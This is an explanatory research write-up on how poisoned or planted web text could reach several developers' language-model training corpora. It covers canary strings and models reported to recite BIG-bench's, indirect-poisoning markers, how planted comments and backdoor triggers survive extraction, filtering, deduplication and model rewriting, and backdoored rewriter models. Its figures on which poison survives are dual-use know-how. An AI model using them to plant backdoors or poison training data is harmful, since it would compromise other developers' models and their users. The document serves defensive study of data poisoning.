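Outsiders can look for traces such as canary strings, unique markers that people put in documents to recognize them later in a model's training data. Most canaries are long random codes. People who create benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, add canaries because a model that has seen the answers in training gets a misleadingly high score.

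The best-known canary string comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that each task contains a random identifier. Developers can search their training text for the identifier and drop every document that contains it, and outsiders can ask a finished model to recite it. The identifier is therefore also an accidental test of whether one public string reaches several developers. The test is demanding because BIG-bench's creators wanted every developer to leave the string out.

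### Why reciting a random string is strong evidence

The BIG-bench identifier is a 128-bit number, usually written as 32 hexadecimal digits. Even if six of those bits were fixed, as they are in many identifiers of this type, a program making a billion guesses per second for the age of the universe would have about a one in 12 billion chance of finding it. A model that outputs the whole string must therefore have been exposed to it somewhere. Even the first eight digits would be hard to guess, at one chance in 4.3 billion.

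Ordinary memorized text is weaker evidence than a canary string. A model that explains how to change a tyre may repeat whole phrases from a web page, but many pages give similar instructions in similar words, so the model could have learned those phrases from other pages.

Short canaries are also weaker evidence than their length suggests. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, has a 28-character canary, but 22 of those characters spell out the benchmark's name and a label. Only the last six look random, which leaves about 16.8 million possibilities. The benchmark's detection rule checks for an exact match, then for near matches, measured by how many character changes would turn the model's output into the canary. A model that produced the first 22 characters from the name and the usual format but made up the last six would still score at least 79% similarity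 (22/28). A near match is therefore convincing only if it includes most of the random part.

### Which models have recited the BIG-bench canary

At least six models from four developers have reportedly reproduced the string. Most of the evidence comes from blogs and forums. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) is a short second-hand note on two of the models. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *reasons to care about canary strings*, names five, including two from late 2025.

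| Model | Developer | Released | Who reported it | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | jmason.ie (for the base model); *reasons to care about canary strings* | Prompts not given |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 2024 | *reasons to care about canary strings* | Prompts not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 2024 | jmason.ie; *reasons to care about canary strings* | Prompts not given |
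| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | A forum user | Three questions in one conversation |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 2025 | *reasons to care about canary strings* | Prompts not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2025 | *reasons to care about canary strings* | Prompts not given |

The Llama test is described in the most detail. The user began on Meta's own chat site, but the model there found the string through a web search, so the result was not evidence that it had trained on the string. The user then switched to a site for comparing models that appeared to offer no search, and asked what a canary string is, whether the model knew of BIG-bench's, and whether it could try to provide the value. In response to the second question, the model said it had no specific knowledge of the string, but it gave the correct value in response to the third. The user got this result on the first attempt and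 did not repeat the test.

OpenAI also acknowledged in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data. According to jmason.ie, someone tested the base model on 19 tasks and found that it could reproduce large portions of the code for four of them. This is much better evidence than the canary alone that the benchmark files themselves were in the corpus.

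Google's filtering practice explains the Gemini case. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company does not filter on canary strings and removes benchmark material by other methods. The post describes those methods as weaker. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini disagreed, because Google's approach is designed to catch benchmark questions even on pages without a canary. Both could be partly right, because a search for benchmark questions might miss related material that carries the canary, such as discussions of the benchmark.

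It is harder to explain how Claude Opus 4.5 learned the canary string. According to the system card released with the model, Anthropic removed documents that contained the BIG-bench canary or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center, along with some associated documents. It also removed documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test. The filters still missed some test material because of differences in formatting. They might have missed the canary for the same reason, but Anthropic does not discuss how the model learned it.

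The system card also contains an example of memorization without a canary. The model worked through a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and ended with the sum 27,903 + 32,768. This equals 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic then found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-generated answers in the training corpus.

If a developer can miss copies of a test that it is actively looking for, it could also miss poisoned documents, which it cannot compare against an original. However, Anthropic's filters targeted test material, so their failures do not show what share of poisoned documents would get through.

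### What a recited canary leaves open

The string could have reached the four developers through different pages. Blog posts about evaluation quote it, and several other benchmarks include it in their own longer canaries. A model can therefore reproduce the string without having been trained on any BIG-bench questions. Training data can also include text that other models wrote, so one developer's model might have learned the string from a published conversation with another developer's model.

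*AgentFairBench* shows how reusing a canary string makes it harder to tell where a model picked it up. The same string is in the benchmark's public repository and on every item of an unpublished test set. If a model recites the string and its developer never had access to the repository, the benchmark's rules treat this as a sign that the private items leaked. But outsiders can rarely establish that a developer had no copy of the repository. Using a different string in each place would solve this problem.

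A model's failure to recite a canary is weak evidence that the string was absent from its training data. Its developer may have trained it not to repeat memorized text, or may block such text in the output. The answer can also depend on how the question is worded. When the forum user who tested Llama asked GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, about "BIG-BENCH" in capitals, it made up a short code and described a test suite that doesn't exist. When the user wrote "BIG-bench", it usually recognized the benchmark. Developers can also remove pages that contain the canary but keep copies of the same questions without it. The model would then fail the canary test despite having seen the questions.

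Reciting a string is also a much simpler behaviour than a backdoor. A model can recite the canary just by continuing a sequence it has seen, but to answer in German at the invented word, it has to connect that word with a change in how it responds to questions of every kind. The BIG-bench cases are therefore good evidence that text from the public web can reach several developers, but little evidence about whether their models would learn the same backdoor. They also suggest that a memorized string can survive post-training, since most of the models in the table are finished assistants, though the developers probably had little reason to train this string away.

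### How repetition affects memory

The BIG-bench canary was unusually easy to memorize because so many files and pages contain it. Repetition generally strengthens a model's memory of a text, but a single copy can have a measurable effect. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on dozens of models whose pretraining text contained different numbers of copies of MATH, a mathematics test. The fitted curves suggest that with one copy of the test in the corpus, a model can reach a lower loss, meaning it predicts text better, than it could with any amount of training on the clean corpus.

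The effect can also fade. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) put benchmark questions into the training data four times each and found that they affected the results less in longer training runs. Neither experiment measured whether a model could recite a random string, so they do not show how many copies of a canary a developer's model would need to recite it.

Deduplication would leave many copies of a canary in place if the pages around them differed.

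### Markers that work without recitation

Some tests check for memorization using the probabilities a model assigns to text, without asking it to recite anything. Min-K% Prob averages the probabilities of the least likely tokens in a passage, because text the model has seen should contain fewer very unlikely tokens. Another method, which *Train Once, Answer All* includes in its comparison, adds a rare token to a text and checks whether the model's loss on that text is unusually low. A third adds random noise to the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but only someone who controls the training can do this, so it would not work for web pages. The first two need detailed probabilities, which developers of closed models often do not provide.

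Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, developed a marker that needs less access. A dataset's owner picks a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten random tokens. An ordinary canary puts the two together in the training text, but a developer can stop the model from repeating them by blocking any output that matches its training data. The team instead wrote texts that do not contain the secret sequence but change the model in a similar way.

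Training on any text slightly shifts a model's weights. The researchers used their own model to adjust the planted texts until, together, they would shift the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret sequence. They call this indirect data poisoning. It creates a small backdoor, with the secret prompt as the trigger and the meaningless response as a harmless payload. The planted texts do not contain the full secret, but the example printed in the paper includes short runs of tokens from the end of it, so the model probably learns the secret partly from these fragments.

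#### The detection test

To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The vocabulary in the experiments had 49,136 tokens, so a randomly chosen token would be in the top 20 by luck about once in 2,457 tries (20/49,136). For a response of n tokens, the chance that a model with no exposure to the dataset gets at least t of them right is:

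p = Σ C(n, i) × (20/49,136)ⁱ × (1 − 20/49,136)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = t to n

If all five tokens of a five-token response are among the model's top 20 predictions, the p-value is about 10⁻¹⁷. The calculation is exact because the owner chose the response at random, and it does not require a clean model for comparison.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. With four secrets of five tokens each, their test on the largest model gave p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The best competing method, a canary test that compares the model's loss with what chance would produce, gave p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The poison rate in the main experiments was 0.003%, or about 300,000 of the 10 billion tokens used to train the largest model. They summarize their requirement as less than 0.005%.

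The smaller models learned the secrets less well. With five-token responses, the share of response tokens in the top 20 was 20% for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. These figures did not change after another billion tokens of clean training, but that training used the same kind of text as pretraining, so the result does not show whether the marker would survive post-training. The figures may also depend heavily on the choice of secret, because the middle model reached only 25% in a separate test with a single secret.

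#### Would the marker reach and affect other developers' models?

The main obstacle would be getting the texts into a corpus. Bouaziz and colleagues inserted them directly, and the example in the paper is mostly disjointed words. They ran a quality classifier from NVIDIA on the planted texts, and it labelled every one as low quality. They also repeated the texts to reach the chosen poison rate, and deduplication would remove identical copies. A developer with a strict filter would probably drop the whole set.

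Once the texts were in the training data, they worked in models other than the one used to write them. The team tested every pairing of the three model sizes. Texts written with the largest model worked better on the smallest (p = 3 × 10⁻¹¹) than texts written with a model of the smallest size (p = 8 × 10⁻⁴). The largest model also used a different form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another, so the marker still worked despite a small difference in architecture. But all the models were Transformers, the standard design for language models, and the team trained them with the same recipe on similar data, so they varied much less than different developers' models do.

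In another test, the team wrote the texts for one tokenizer and trained a 360-million-parameter model that used Llama 3's. Averaged over two training runs and five secrets, 59% of the response tokens were in the top 20. This is far more than expected by chance, but the exact p-value no longer applies, because tokens drawn at random from one vocabulary become an uneven mix of tokens in another, and some of those are easier to guess. Bouaziz and colleagues suggest that drawing the secret differently might restore the exact p-value, but they did not test this.

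## How crawling, deduplication and quality filters treat planted text

A poisoned document can be ordinary prose, such as a comment under a news article, as well as disjointed words like the marker texts of Bouaziz and colleagues. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such comments would reach a finished corpus. Their method, HalfLife, inserts text into stored copies of crawled pages and runs these copies through the public tools used to build Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3.

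### The estimate for public comments

HalfLife multiplies three probabilities, each of which counts only the cases that passed the step before:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments with their own question-and-answer pairs, averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through resiliparse, Dolma 3's extraction program, and Dolma 3's filters.

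| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% |
| Inserted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes the rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

The last three steps together keep 5.5% of pages, and all five keep about 0.13%, or one crawled page in 740. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

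The 0.13% applies to a page picked at random from the crawl, and most such pages have no comments. For a comment already on a page, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. The 4% figure corresponds to the inclusion probability pᵢ.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, while Wikipedia's share is of a much smaller, cleaned collection. It also assumes that an attacker comments on every page that has comments.

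An attacker could not post on all of the 3.4% of pages with comments, since some no longer accept comments or require an account. A supporting table in the paper suggests that visitors can post without an account on about 23% of the pages with comments. Counting only those pages would lower the 0.13% to about 0.03%. But the 23% is uncertain, because the table lists 372,883 pages with comments, while 3.4% of the 181,857 scanned pages is only about 6,200.

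Because posting on real websites could have harmed users, the team posted comments only on test sites they ran themselves, to confirm that such comments show up in the extracted text. The 4% therefore doesn't account for spam protection, moderators who delete comments, or the chance that the crawler never returns after someone posts. These would all lower the figure, although a comment has several chances to be collected if Common Crawl visits the page repeatedly.

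### Why the comment's wording made little difference

Dolma 3's filters accept or reject whole pages, and a 37-word comment is a small part of most pages. Two of the team's results suggest that whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it. With the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed the filters, compared with 5.5% with planted comments, a difference the team does not consider significant. The team also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on how earlier versions had fared, but survival did not rise significantly.

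If the surrounding page determines whether a planted comment is kept, the overlap between two corpora's ordinary pages should be a reasonable guide to how many planted comments they would share, provided both extraction programs keep comments. In that case, comments on similar pages may also be kept or dropped together, which makes the expected count N × pᵢ less reliable.

Together, the rules and the English filters kept 11.6% of the pages with comments, roughly in line with the 15.4% of all crawled documents that Ettinger and colleagues kept at the same stage for Dolma 3. Many of the pages that failed the English filters were presumably in other languages, so a developer building a multilingual corpus could keep a larger share of the comments.

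Other pipelines clean pages line by line, which could make a comment's own wording matter more. *FLUX* compares this approach with rejecting whole documents. In its test, rejecting whole documents left 23.4 billion tokens, 44.8% fewer than filtering by address and language alone, because it discarded good text along with the noisy lines around it. The FLUX pipeline therefore removes noisy lines and tries to keep the rest. Such a pipeline could remove a comment from a page it keeps, or keep a comment on a page that a whole-document filter would have rejected. HalfLife did not test this.

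#### Advertisements

Advertisers can also place text on pages they do not own, so Graf and colleagues applied the same analysis to automatically placed advertisements. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl does not do.

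Some crawlers do run scripts, so the team fetched 10,000 of the pages again in a browser that runs them. Most slots then filled, but 76% of them held a separate frame whose contents the crawler could not read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but this was all automatic topic suggestions and stray code rather than text written by advertisers. Text that every human visitor sees can therefore have almost no chance of entering a corpus, while a comment further down the same page has a chance of a few percent.

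### What deduplication removes

The effect of deduplication on planted text depends on whether a pipeline looks for identical documents, near-identical documents or repeated passages. A passage-level search deletes repeats of long stretches of text but leaves the rest of each document. Ettinger and colleagues used all three kinds of search for Dolma 3. Their passage-level step, which they aimed at headers, footers and similar filler, removed 14% of the remaining text and kept at least one copy of each repeated passage.

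*The FineWeb Datasets* gives the exact odds for its near-duplicate search. The program reduces each document to 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. If s is the fraction of five-word runs that the documents share, each number agrees with probability s, and the chance of a match is:

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This gives a 56% chance of a match for documents that are 70% similar, 77% at 75% similarity and 98.8% at 85%. The program also links matches into chains, so if A matches B and B matches C, it groups all three and keeps only one, chosen at random.

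Suppose someone plants 1,000 documents in one of three forms, and a developer searches all of them together:

| 1,000 planted documents | Left after exact deduplication | Left after near-duplicate removal |
|---|---|---|
| Identical pages | 1 | 1 |
| Pages that are 85% similar to one another | 1,000 | About 1 |
| Different pages that carry the same short comment | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the third case, two 1,000-word pages with the same 37-word comment share only about 1.7% of their five-word runs, and the formula gives a chance of a match below one in a trillion. This explains why the deduplication filter in the HalfLife simulation had no effect. A passage-level search could in principle keep all 1,000 pages but delete the comment from 999 of them. Graf and colleagues did not test this, because their filter compares whole documents.

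Their sample was also too small to reveal most duplicates. *The FineWeb Datasets* simulates a collection of 20 trillion tokens made of 100 identical snapshots. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document appeared only once, although the full collection contained each one 100 times. HalfLife drew its pages from a single real snapshot, so its sample could not include copies from other snapshots. Ettinger and colleagues compared 104 snapshots and removed three quarters of their documents as duplicates.

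#### Within one crawl or across crawls

Common Crawl often stores the same page in many snapshots. A developer can remove duplicates within each snapshot, which leaves one copy per snapshot, or across all of them, which leaves one copy in total. When the FineWeb team removed near-duplicates across 96 snapshots, 4 trillion tokens remained, compared with 20 trillion when it treated each snapshot separately. Removing them across all snapshots cut as much as 90% of the text from the oldest ones.

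The team had expected that removing duplicates across snapshots would produce better models, but the results were barely better than with no deduplication. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text that remained was worse than the 90% that had been removed, with more advertising and keyword lists. The team therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese models, does the same for its Common Crawl data. *FineWeb2* (2025) and Dolma 3 both remove duplicates across snapshots.

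The effect of deduplication on planted text depends on which copy a developer keeps. Suppose Common Crawl stores a page in 20 snapshots, and someone adds a comment to the page after the tenth. Because the comment is short, the versions with and without it are near-duplicates.

- A developer who works within each snapshot could end up with ten copies of the comment.
- A developer who searches all snapshots and keeps the latest version, as Dolma 3's near-duplicate step does, would have one.
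- One who keeps a random version would have a 50% chance of having the comment.
- One who keeps the earliest would not have it.

Duplicate searches that nominally cover a whole collection can also miss copies. Ettinger and colleagues searched their whole collection for exact duplicates, but split it into 32 parts and searched for near-duplicates within each part. If they assigned documents to the parts at random, up to 32 near-copies of a text could remain, one in each part.

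Some developers add copies back after deduplication. *FineWeb2* records how many duplicates each surviving document had and uses the count to decide which documents to repeat in training. This could partly restore the weight of a planted text that originally had many copies.

#### The order of the steps

The order of deduplication and filtering also matters when filters treat near-copies differently, as Tokpanov and colleagues observed in DCLM. Suppose ten near-copies of a page each have an independent 50% chance of passing a filter. If a developer deduplicates first, only one copy reaches the filter, and the text has a 50% chance of surviving. If the developer filters first, there is a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) that at least one copy passes, and deduplication then keeps one.

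Developers differ on whether to deduplicate or filter first. The *FineWeb2* team removed duplicates before filtering so that they could see how each filter affected the final data. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), another pipeline for Common Crawl, starts with fast quality rules so that later steps, which take more compute, don't process text that would fail anyway. Dolma 3 applies its rules before deduplication and its quality classifier afterwards.

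Reflection's pipeline for Beam may be closer to what companies do now. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it looks for duplicates both within each source and across the whole mixture. After the exact and near-duplicate searches, it usually checks each suspected pair by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. It then drops the lower-ranked document, with rank based partly on source and quality. If someone planted a near-copy of a page from a preferred source, the pipeline would therefore drop the copy and keep the original. For very repetitive groups, the company sometimes skipped the edit-distance check to save computing time, and it accepts that it removes some documents wrongly. A set of planted documents that share much of their wording could therefore shrink further than their exact similarity would suggest.

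### How the published recipes differ

Graf and colleagues caution that pipelines other than Dolma 3 may give different inclusion probabilities. The table compares Dolma 3 with two other open pipelines, including DCLM's, which Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe in *DataComp-LM*.

| | FineWeb | DCLM | Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl data | 96 snapshots, 2013–2024 | Everything before 2023 | 104 snapshots, through 2024 |
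| Extraction program | trafilatura | resiliparse | resiliparse |
| Deduplication | Near-duplicates, within each snapshot | Near-duplicate documents and paragraphs | Identical documents, near-duplicates and long passages, across snapshots |
| Learned quality classifier | None (FineWeb-Edu adds one for educational value) | Keeps the top 10% | Sets cut-offs by topic and repeats the best pages up to seven times |

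To build Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues reused DCLM's extracted text where they could, closely followed its rules, and trained their classifier partly on the same examples of good writing. The HalfLife results for extraction and rules therefore probably hold approximately for DCLM, but they are a weaker guide to FineWeb.

#### Extraction

The three extraction programs that Li and colleagues compared in *Beyond a Single Extractor* also differ in how much text survives DCLM's filters. Resiliparse yielded 193 billion tokens, trafilatura 135 billion and jusText 124 billion. On 27% of web domains with at least 50 surviving pages, one program accounted for at least 60% of those pages. If two developers use different extraction programs, many more of the planted documents concentrated on a few sites could therefore survive one developer's filtering than the other's.

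These figures describe ordinary pages, and the programs may differ more in how they treat comments. JusText favours blocks of full sentences. Trafilatura's documentation says it extracts comments, but turbohtml's migration guide, *From trafilatura*, notes that comment extraction is a setting. A developer who used the same program as FineWeb but turned this setting off would lose most planted comments before any filter ran. The 71.9% from HalfLife is for resiliparse only.

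Developers have little reason to settle on the same text extraction program. In the *DataComp-LM* tests, models trained on text from resiliparse and trafilatura scored 24.1 and 24.5 on a set of benchmark tasks, and the team chose resiliparse mainly because it ran eight times faster. Two deduplication methods also gave nearly equal scores. Developers may therefore choose tools for speed or convenience, and they can continue to differ in which pages they keep.

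*Beyond a Single Extractor* proposes keeping every page that survives with at least one of the three programs, which increased DCLM's yield by up to 71% without lowering benchmark scores. Developers who did this would also keep more planted text, because a document would need to pass with only one program.

#### Quality classifiers

Differences between quality classifiers could change the inclusion probability even more. In the HalfLife simulation, 8.4% of inserted comments remained before the classifier (0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404). Dolma 3's classifier then passed 47.1% of the pages, which gives the 4%. If DCLM's classifier passed pages with comments at its usual rate of 10%, about 0.8% would remain. A pipeline without a classifier would keep the full 8.4%. The classifier step alone could therefore make the same planted comments ten times as likely to enter one corpus as another.

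This calculation is rough because it assumes that the earlier steps work equally well everywhere and that pages with comments are no better or worse than average. FineWeb has no learned classifier, but its own extra rules remove about 22% of the tokens. Graf and colleagues did not apply HalfLife to DCLM or FineWeb, so the tenfold difference is an estimate.

#### Whether filters will stay strict

Strict filtering became popular because it improved benchmark scores. In *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues found that models scored 41.0 when the classifier kept the top 10% of pages and 38.7 when it kept the top 20%. *FLUX* reports that text filtered only by web address and language produced worse models throughout a training run of 10.6 billion tokens.

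*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) challenges this practice. In its experiments, models trained on an unfiltered pool eventually overtook those trained on every filtered version. The two findings are compatible if filtering helps short training runs and hurts long ones, where a small filtered corpus runs out of new text. Developers with very large computing budgets would then have the most reason to relax their filters. If one of them removed the filters that HalfLife simulated, a comment that survived extraction would be about 18 times as likely to reach the corpus (1/0.055), unless deduplication removed it.

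## What happens to planted text when a model rewrites it

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, so a planted comment that gets through extraction and filtering may still not reach the trained model in its original words. The rewriter can drop the planted words entirely. It can also turn one page into several versions that all make the same claim.

### Why and how developers rewrite

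Developers want more good text than the web supplies. They can train on the same text repeatedly, but the benefit shrinks after about four passes. Rewriting it with a model presents the same facts in new words, cleans up badly written pages and produces formats that are rare online, such as conversations. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by the data-curation company DatologyAI, estimates that conversations make up less than 2.7% of web text, although people mostly use language models by chatting.

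Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced the method, which they called WRAP, in *Rephrasing the Web*. They had an open model with 7 billion parameters paraphrase pages from C4 in four styles: language a toddler could understand, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because the model often lost information when it rephrased longer ones. Training on a mixture of original and rewritten pages was about three times as fast as training on the originals alone.

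*BeyondWeb* distinguishes rewriting web pages from generating text from scratch. A rewriting model takes the web page as input, so planted content can pass into its output. A model that writes a textbook chapter from scratch takes at most a topic from the web, so any planted content in the chapter would have to come from what the model learned in training.

Current pipelines rewrite only some of their text. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues rewrote only the lowest and highest of five quality levels. They left out the middle three, which hold 78% of the original tokens, because they lacked the time and computing resources. Most text planted in that corpus would therefore not be rewritten.

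Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, rewrites text about general knowledge and mathematics, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). It splits long documents into chunks, rewrites them one at a time and joins the results. For the knowledge texts, it then checks that each rewrite matches its source in meaning, which Su and colleagues did not do.

Developers have little reason to choose the same rewriting model. In DatologyAI's tests, models from different families produced similarly useful text, and rewriters with more than 3 billion parameters gave little further benefit. Two developers could therefore rewrite the same planted page with different models and instructions.

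### Whether the originals stay in the corpus

Rewriting cannot remove a poisoned document if the developer also trains on the original pages. Nemotron-CC includes its originals, even the low-scoring pages that it also includes in rewritten form. Maini and colleagues mixed original and rewritten text in equal amounts so that their models would also learn to handle typos and clumsy writing. But their models scored 49.4 on a set of general benchmarks both with and without the originals, so a developer who cares mainly about such scores could leave the originals out.

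The rewritten pages and the ordinary pages in a mixture can also come from different datasets. In its main comparisons, DatologyAI took 40% of the training tokens from rewritten DCLM pages and 60% from RedPajama, so the mixture would often lack the original version of a rewritten page. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), which released FinePhrase, a rewritten dataset of 486 billion tokens, likewise treats the choice of text to rewrite as separate from the choice of text to mix in.

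Rewritten text can make up a large share of a model's training data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mixture for which DatologyAI produced about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text. If all of that text was included, it makes up about a third of the mixture. Moonshot AI gives no overall share for Kimi K2. *BeyondWeb*, a DatologyAI paper, also lists Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among models whose developers report substantial use of rewriting or gains from it, but DatologyAI sells this kind of service and has an interest in presenting it as standard.

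SYNTH is the extreme case, a corpus that contains only synthetic text. According to *It's All Training* (2026), SYNTH's creators built it from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. An edit to one of those articles might have a direct way into such a corpus, but a comment under a news article would not.

Like other open corpora, public rewritten datasets such as Nemotron-CC and FinePhrase can link the outcomes of developers who use them. A company that rewrites text for several customers could similarly link its customers' outcomes.

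### Which planted content survived a rewrite

To test rewriting directly, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed all of Dolma 3's filters and inserted four types of poison from Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They split each page into paragraphs of at most 225 words. Using an instruction from WRAP, they had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph separately in high-quality English like that on Wikipedia. They then rejoined the paragraphs and checked what was left of the poison.

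| Planted content | What counted as survival | Documents | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | Both the trigger and garbled text | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeat of the question | The same wording before and just after the trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| Harmful question with a trigger, then a harmful answer | The trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| The same documents | The harmful answer | 300 | 70.0% |
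| Claim that one company is better than a rival, with no trigger | The claim | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting seems to destroy exact strings more often than assertions. The best evidence comes from the harmful-question documents, because Graf and colleagues measured both outcomes on the same pages. The answer survived in 210 of them and the trigger in only 20. Other triggers they tried survived at similar or lower rates. The difference makes sense because a paraphrase is meant to preserve meaning, and a meaningless string looks like a typing error. A rewriter would probably treat the invented word in the bicycle post the same way, and might also translate the German.

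At least 190 of the 300 harmful-question documents kept the harmful answer but lost the trigger. A model could not learn the intended backdoor from these documents, but it could still learn a general tendency to answer harmful questions. Ordinary safety tests are more likely to find that tendency than a backdoor.

Whether a backdoor survives rewriting depends heavily on whether the developer also keeps the original documents. In the earlier example, developer A ends up with 1,000 poisoned documents, and its model needs 250 to learn the backdoor. If the payload is random characters and A trains only on rewritten text, about 12 usable documents remain and the backdoor probably fails. If A keeps the originals, all 1,000 stay in the training data. Two developers could therefore collect the same poisoned pages and rewrite them in the same way, but release models that behave differently because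 only one kept the originals.

#### How far the result generalizes

The test used one model, GPT-4o-mini, and one instruction, the request for Wikipedia-style text. Other instructions could give higher or lower survival rates. Su and colleagues tell their rewriter to preserve concrete details such as numbers, which might protect an unusual name. In another instruction, they tell it to disregard uninformative content, which might remove a reader's comment altogether. Some of their passages are several times longer than those in WRAP, and they noticed that longer inputs led to oversimplified output, so claims might survive less often in Nemotron-CC than in the test. Moonshot AI's check on meaning could make claims survive more often, since it should catch rewrites that lose them, but it is less likely to catch rewrites that lose a meaningless string.

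All the triggers in this experiment were strings. A backdoor described in ordinary prose and triggered by meaning might survive rewriting, as other assertions do.

The 65.3% is the share of pages that still contained the claim after rewriting. The team did not train a model on the rewritten text, so they did not measure the claim's effect. A rewritten claim might be less effective because its format has changed. The planted claims were in question-and-answer form, and only 34.3% of the pages kept both the claim and that form. In the team's separate training experiments, which used poison that no model had rewritten, the labels "Q" and "A" made little difference before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the largest model's preference for the favoured company was 2.2 percentage points above the clean model's with the labels and 0.3 points below it without them. These differences are small, and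 each comparison between two companies used only 20 test pairs, so they are weak evidence that format matters.

### When rewriting multiplies a planted claim

A developer who rewrites a page several times can end up with more copies of a claim than anyone planted. In Nemotron-CC, a page in the highest quality level appears in its original form and in five synthetic versions. Four of these are rewrites: a Wikipedia-style paraphrase, a condensed passage, an extract of the page's knowledge and a list of key facts. For the fifth, Su and colleagues append generated questions and answers to the source passage, apparently without changing its wording.

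If each real rewrite kept planted content at the rates that Graf and colleagues measured, the average numbers would be:

- **A plain claim:** 2 + 4 × 0.653 = 4.6 versions
- **A trigger string:** 2 + 4 × 0.067 = 2.3 versions

This calculation is only an illustration, because it applies rates from one instruction to four different ones. It suggests that the pipeline would multiply claims more than triggers, but that even a trigger could appear more than once. Few pages would be multiplied, since the highest level holds only 13% of the original tokens. The multiplication also happens after deduplication, so 1,000 identical planted pages would yield at most six versions.

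Several rewordings may also teach a claim better than the same number of exact copies. Moonshot AI tested this on an early version of Kimi K2 with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Passes over the text | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.94% |

The model saw each fact about ten times in every case. A false claim that survived rewriting might benefit in the same way, although the experiment tested ordinary reference text, not planted claims. The possible gain in practice is smaller than the table suggests, because the company rewrote each of its large knowledge collections at most twice.

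### When the model that writes the text is itself poisoned

Poison could also enter through the model that produces the synthetic text. Developers often use other companies' models for this. Su and colleagues at NVIDIA used a Mistral model, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus whose newer synthetic data came from open-source models as well as the developer's own. If such a model carried a backdoor, its output might pass the backdoor on to several developers, even if none of them had collected the original poisoned pages.

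Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on data in which 2% of the examples were poisoned, then had it answer ordinary questions. The planted content appeared in at most 0.45% of answers with existing backdoor attacks, and in at most 1.10% with poison that had no trigger. The 1.10% was for a planted falsehood, such as a wrong value for the mathematical constant *e*.

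The team attributes this to how rarely ordinary questions touch on the poisoned subject, which came up in at most 0.24% of the questions in the sets they examined. Adding more poison to the first model's training data would not help the attacker much, because the attacker does not choose the questions. The same should apply to a backdoored rewriter, since ordinary web pages would rarely contain its trigger.

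These low percentages are less reassuring for a very large corpus. At a rate of 0.1%, a million generated texts would include 1,000 with the payload, and Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus. But a text that contains the payload without the trigger does not teach a model to associate the two.

Liang and colleagues also designed an attack specifically to spread through synthetic data. In the backdoor tests of this attack, between 22% and 79% of the answers contained the planted content, compared with 2% of the original training data. They report that models trained on those answers showed the planted behaviour about as often as the first poisoned model did. However, in many of the tests the first model responded to its trigger less reliably than with an ordinary backdoor.

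The low rates at which ordinary attacks spread therefore do not hold for all attacks. But the experiment covered generated answers used in fine-tuning, and the attacker had altered the first model's training examples directly. It did not test whether poisoned web pages could have the same effect on a model that developers later use to rewrite pretraining text.

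## Pretraining experiments on how many poisoned documents are needed

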